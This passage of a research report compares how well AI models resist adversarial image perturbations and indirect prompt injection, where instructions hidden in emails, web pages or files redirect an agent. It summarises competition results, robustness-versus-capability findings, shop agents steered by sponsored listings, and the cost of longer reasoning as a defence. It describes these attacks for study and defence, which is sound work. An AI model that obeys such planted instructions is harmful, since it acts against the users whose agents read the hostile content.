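| LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.2 → 7.4 | 5.7 → 7.0 | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE | 6.7 → 9.2 | 18.8 → 27.2 | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 25.4 → 63.2 | No success in 100 steps | 62.0% → 73.0% |

At the larger limit, the repeats made Delta2 about 2.5 times as hard to attack, but LLaVA-v1.5 only 1.2 times as hard. FARE gained more at the smaller limit, which is closer to what it was trained on, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the repeated text correctly described the object (in the football example, it said that the ball was round) and told the model to trust the text over the image. A real defender wouldn't know the correct answer in advance, so the test shows that robust models follow such an instruction better under attack, but it doesn't show how much ordinary reasoning would help them.

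The last column, which comes closer to normal use, covers the same 200 altered photographs that OpenAI used, with 30 possible answers for each. The models either answered directly or first described the image in detail. McDonald and colleagues report that describing the image first produced a statistically significant gain for FARE and Delta2 but not for LLaVA-v1.5. The difference between the models is small, however, with LLaVA-v1.5 getting 13 more photographs right, FARE 19 and Delta2 22, so this test alone is weak evidence that robust models benefit more. Greater size didn't make up for a lack of robustness. With a longer list of possible answers, an ordinary model with 90 billion weights rose only from 27.0% to 27.5%, and one with 72 billion from 13.0% to 18.0%.

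The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which McDonald and colleagues varied the robustness of a single reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 with 20 billion weights. The original model gained little from thousands of reasoning tokens. After they briefly trained its vision component against attacks, longer reasoning clearly raised its accuracy on the altered photographs. But a version that training had made more robust from the start gained less from reasoning. They suggest that training had already provided most of the possible benefit. A model therefore seems to need some initial robustness for longer reasoning to help, but more robustness doesn't always increase the benefit.

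### Do more capable or more expensive models resist attacks better?

Large public competitions have found only a weak link between how capable or expensive a model is and how hard it is to attack, which suggests that extra computation doesn't protect models generally. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a competition in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Robustness had little relation to size, capability or reasoning. Turning reasoning on helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly, and longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

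A later competition tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent reads. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks tended to succeed less often against more capable models, but with so few models this could easily be chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The researchers conclude that how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's capability.

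Reasoning was off for most of these models, but it was on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable. In the only direct comparison, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,449 successful attacks, of which 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. The true benefit of reasoning may be larger, because some of those attacks had been designed for the reasoning version.

Results from autumn 2026 also conflict. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found that larger models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI resisted planted instructions better, perhaps by enough to justify their higher prices. *INFUSE* (2026) found attack success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano, although GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did not face every attack. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed agents' interactions in controlled ways and compared two DeepSeek models with almost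 equal capability scores. One lost more than ten times as much performance as the other.

Anthropic has made its recent models more robust without charging more. In June 2026, it reported that Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Opus 5 took the lead in July at half the price of Fable 5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and never succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. These figures cover known kinds of attack in Anthropic's own software, so new kinds may still succeed.

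The clearest recent evidence on reasoning itself comes from *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents in simulated online shops. The shops steered agents towards certain products through sponsored listings, delayed charges and similar methods, which are commercial pressure rather than deliberate attacks on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% to 50.0% at medium effort, but did not improve further at high effort.

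In a shop with 2,112 products, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort chose correctly 90.0% of the time without steering, but in none of 50 attempts with steering. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results. Extra reasoning helped little while the model was comparing the wrong products. When Li and colleagues made it establish the user's aim before browsing and check its choice before buying, it succeeded 80.0% of the time.

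### Who pays for longer reasoning

The cost of adversarial training is fixed once the model is finished, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025), a thousand GPT-5 Nano answers for one software-testing task cost $0.74 at low reasoning effort and $4.66 at high effort, and the longer reasoning made the answers less accurate. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found a similar problem more generally, with models sometimes abandoning correct answers as they kept reasoning.

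At those prices, a service that gives a million answers a day would pay an extra $3,920 a day for high effort. In just over a week, the extra cost would exceed the lower estimate for Livermore's record training run. A research group that needs 10,000 answers would pay an extra $39. The defence is therefore cheap for small users and expensive for popular services, whereas a large training run costs less per user as more people use the model.

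The defender also pays for reasoning about the attacker's text. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, the customer whose agent reads the page pays for that reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues suggest saving the longest reasoning for high-stakes cases. Using high reasoning effort for 1% of GPT-5 Nano's answers would raise the bill by only about 5%. But the service would need a reliable way to identify the high-stakes cases, and attackers would try to make their requests look routine.

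Groups without a frontier model can study the effect. At about two FLOPs per weight for each token, 16,000 reasoning tokens from a 32-billion-weight model take

2 × 32 × 10^9 × 16,000 ≈ 10^15 FLOPs

One H100 would need just under two hours for a thousand such answers at the speed assumed for the lower Livermore estimate, about 150 trillion operations a second. At the same price of $10.92 an hour, that would cost about $21. Generating text one token at a time is usually less efficient, but even at a tenth of that speed the work would take about 19 hours and cost about $210. Dziemian and colleagues have also publicly released their testing software. Outsiders can buy longer reasoning from commercial models too, though they usually can't read it to find out why an attack failed. Wu and colleagues complain that OpenAI gave few details of how it lengthened the reasoning.

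Defending against altered images also requires some training. McDonald and colleagues made InternVL more robust on one machine with four H100s, which is within reach of many university groups. Delta2, which benefited most from extra computation in the PGD tests, relied on ΔCLIP, whose web-scale training cost an estimated $135,000. A developer who wants that level of protection has to pay for the training and then for the extra computation on every answer.
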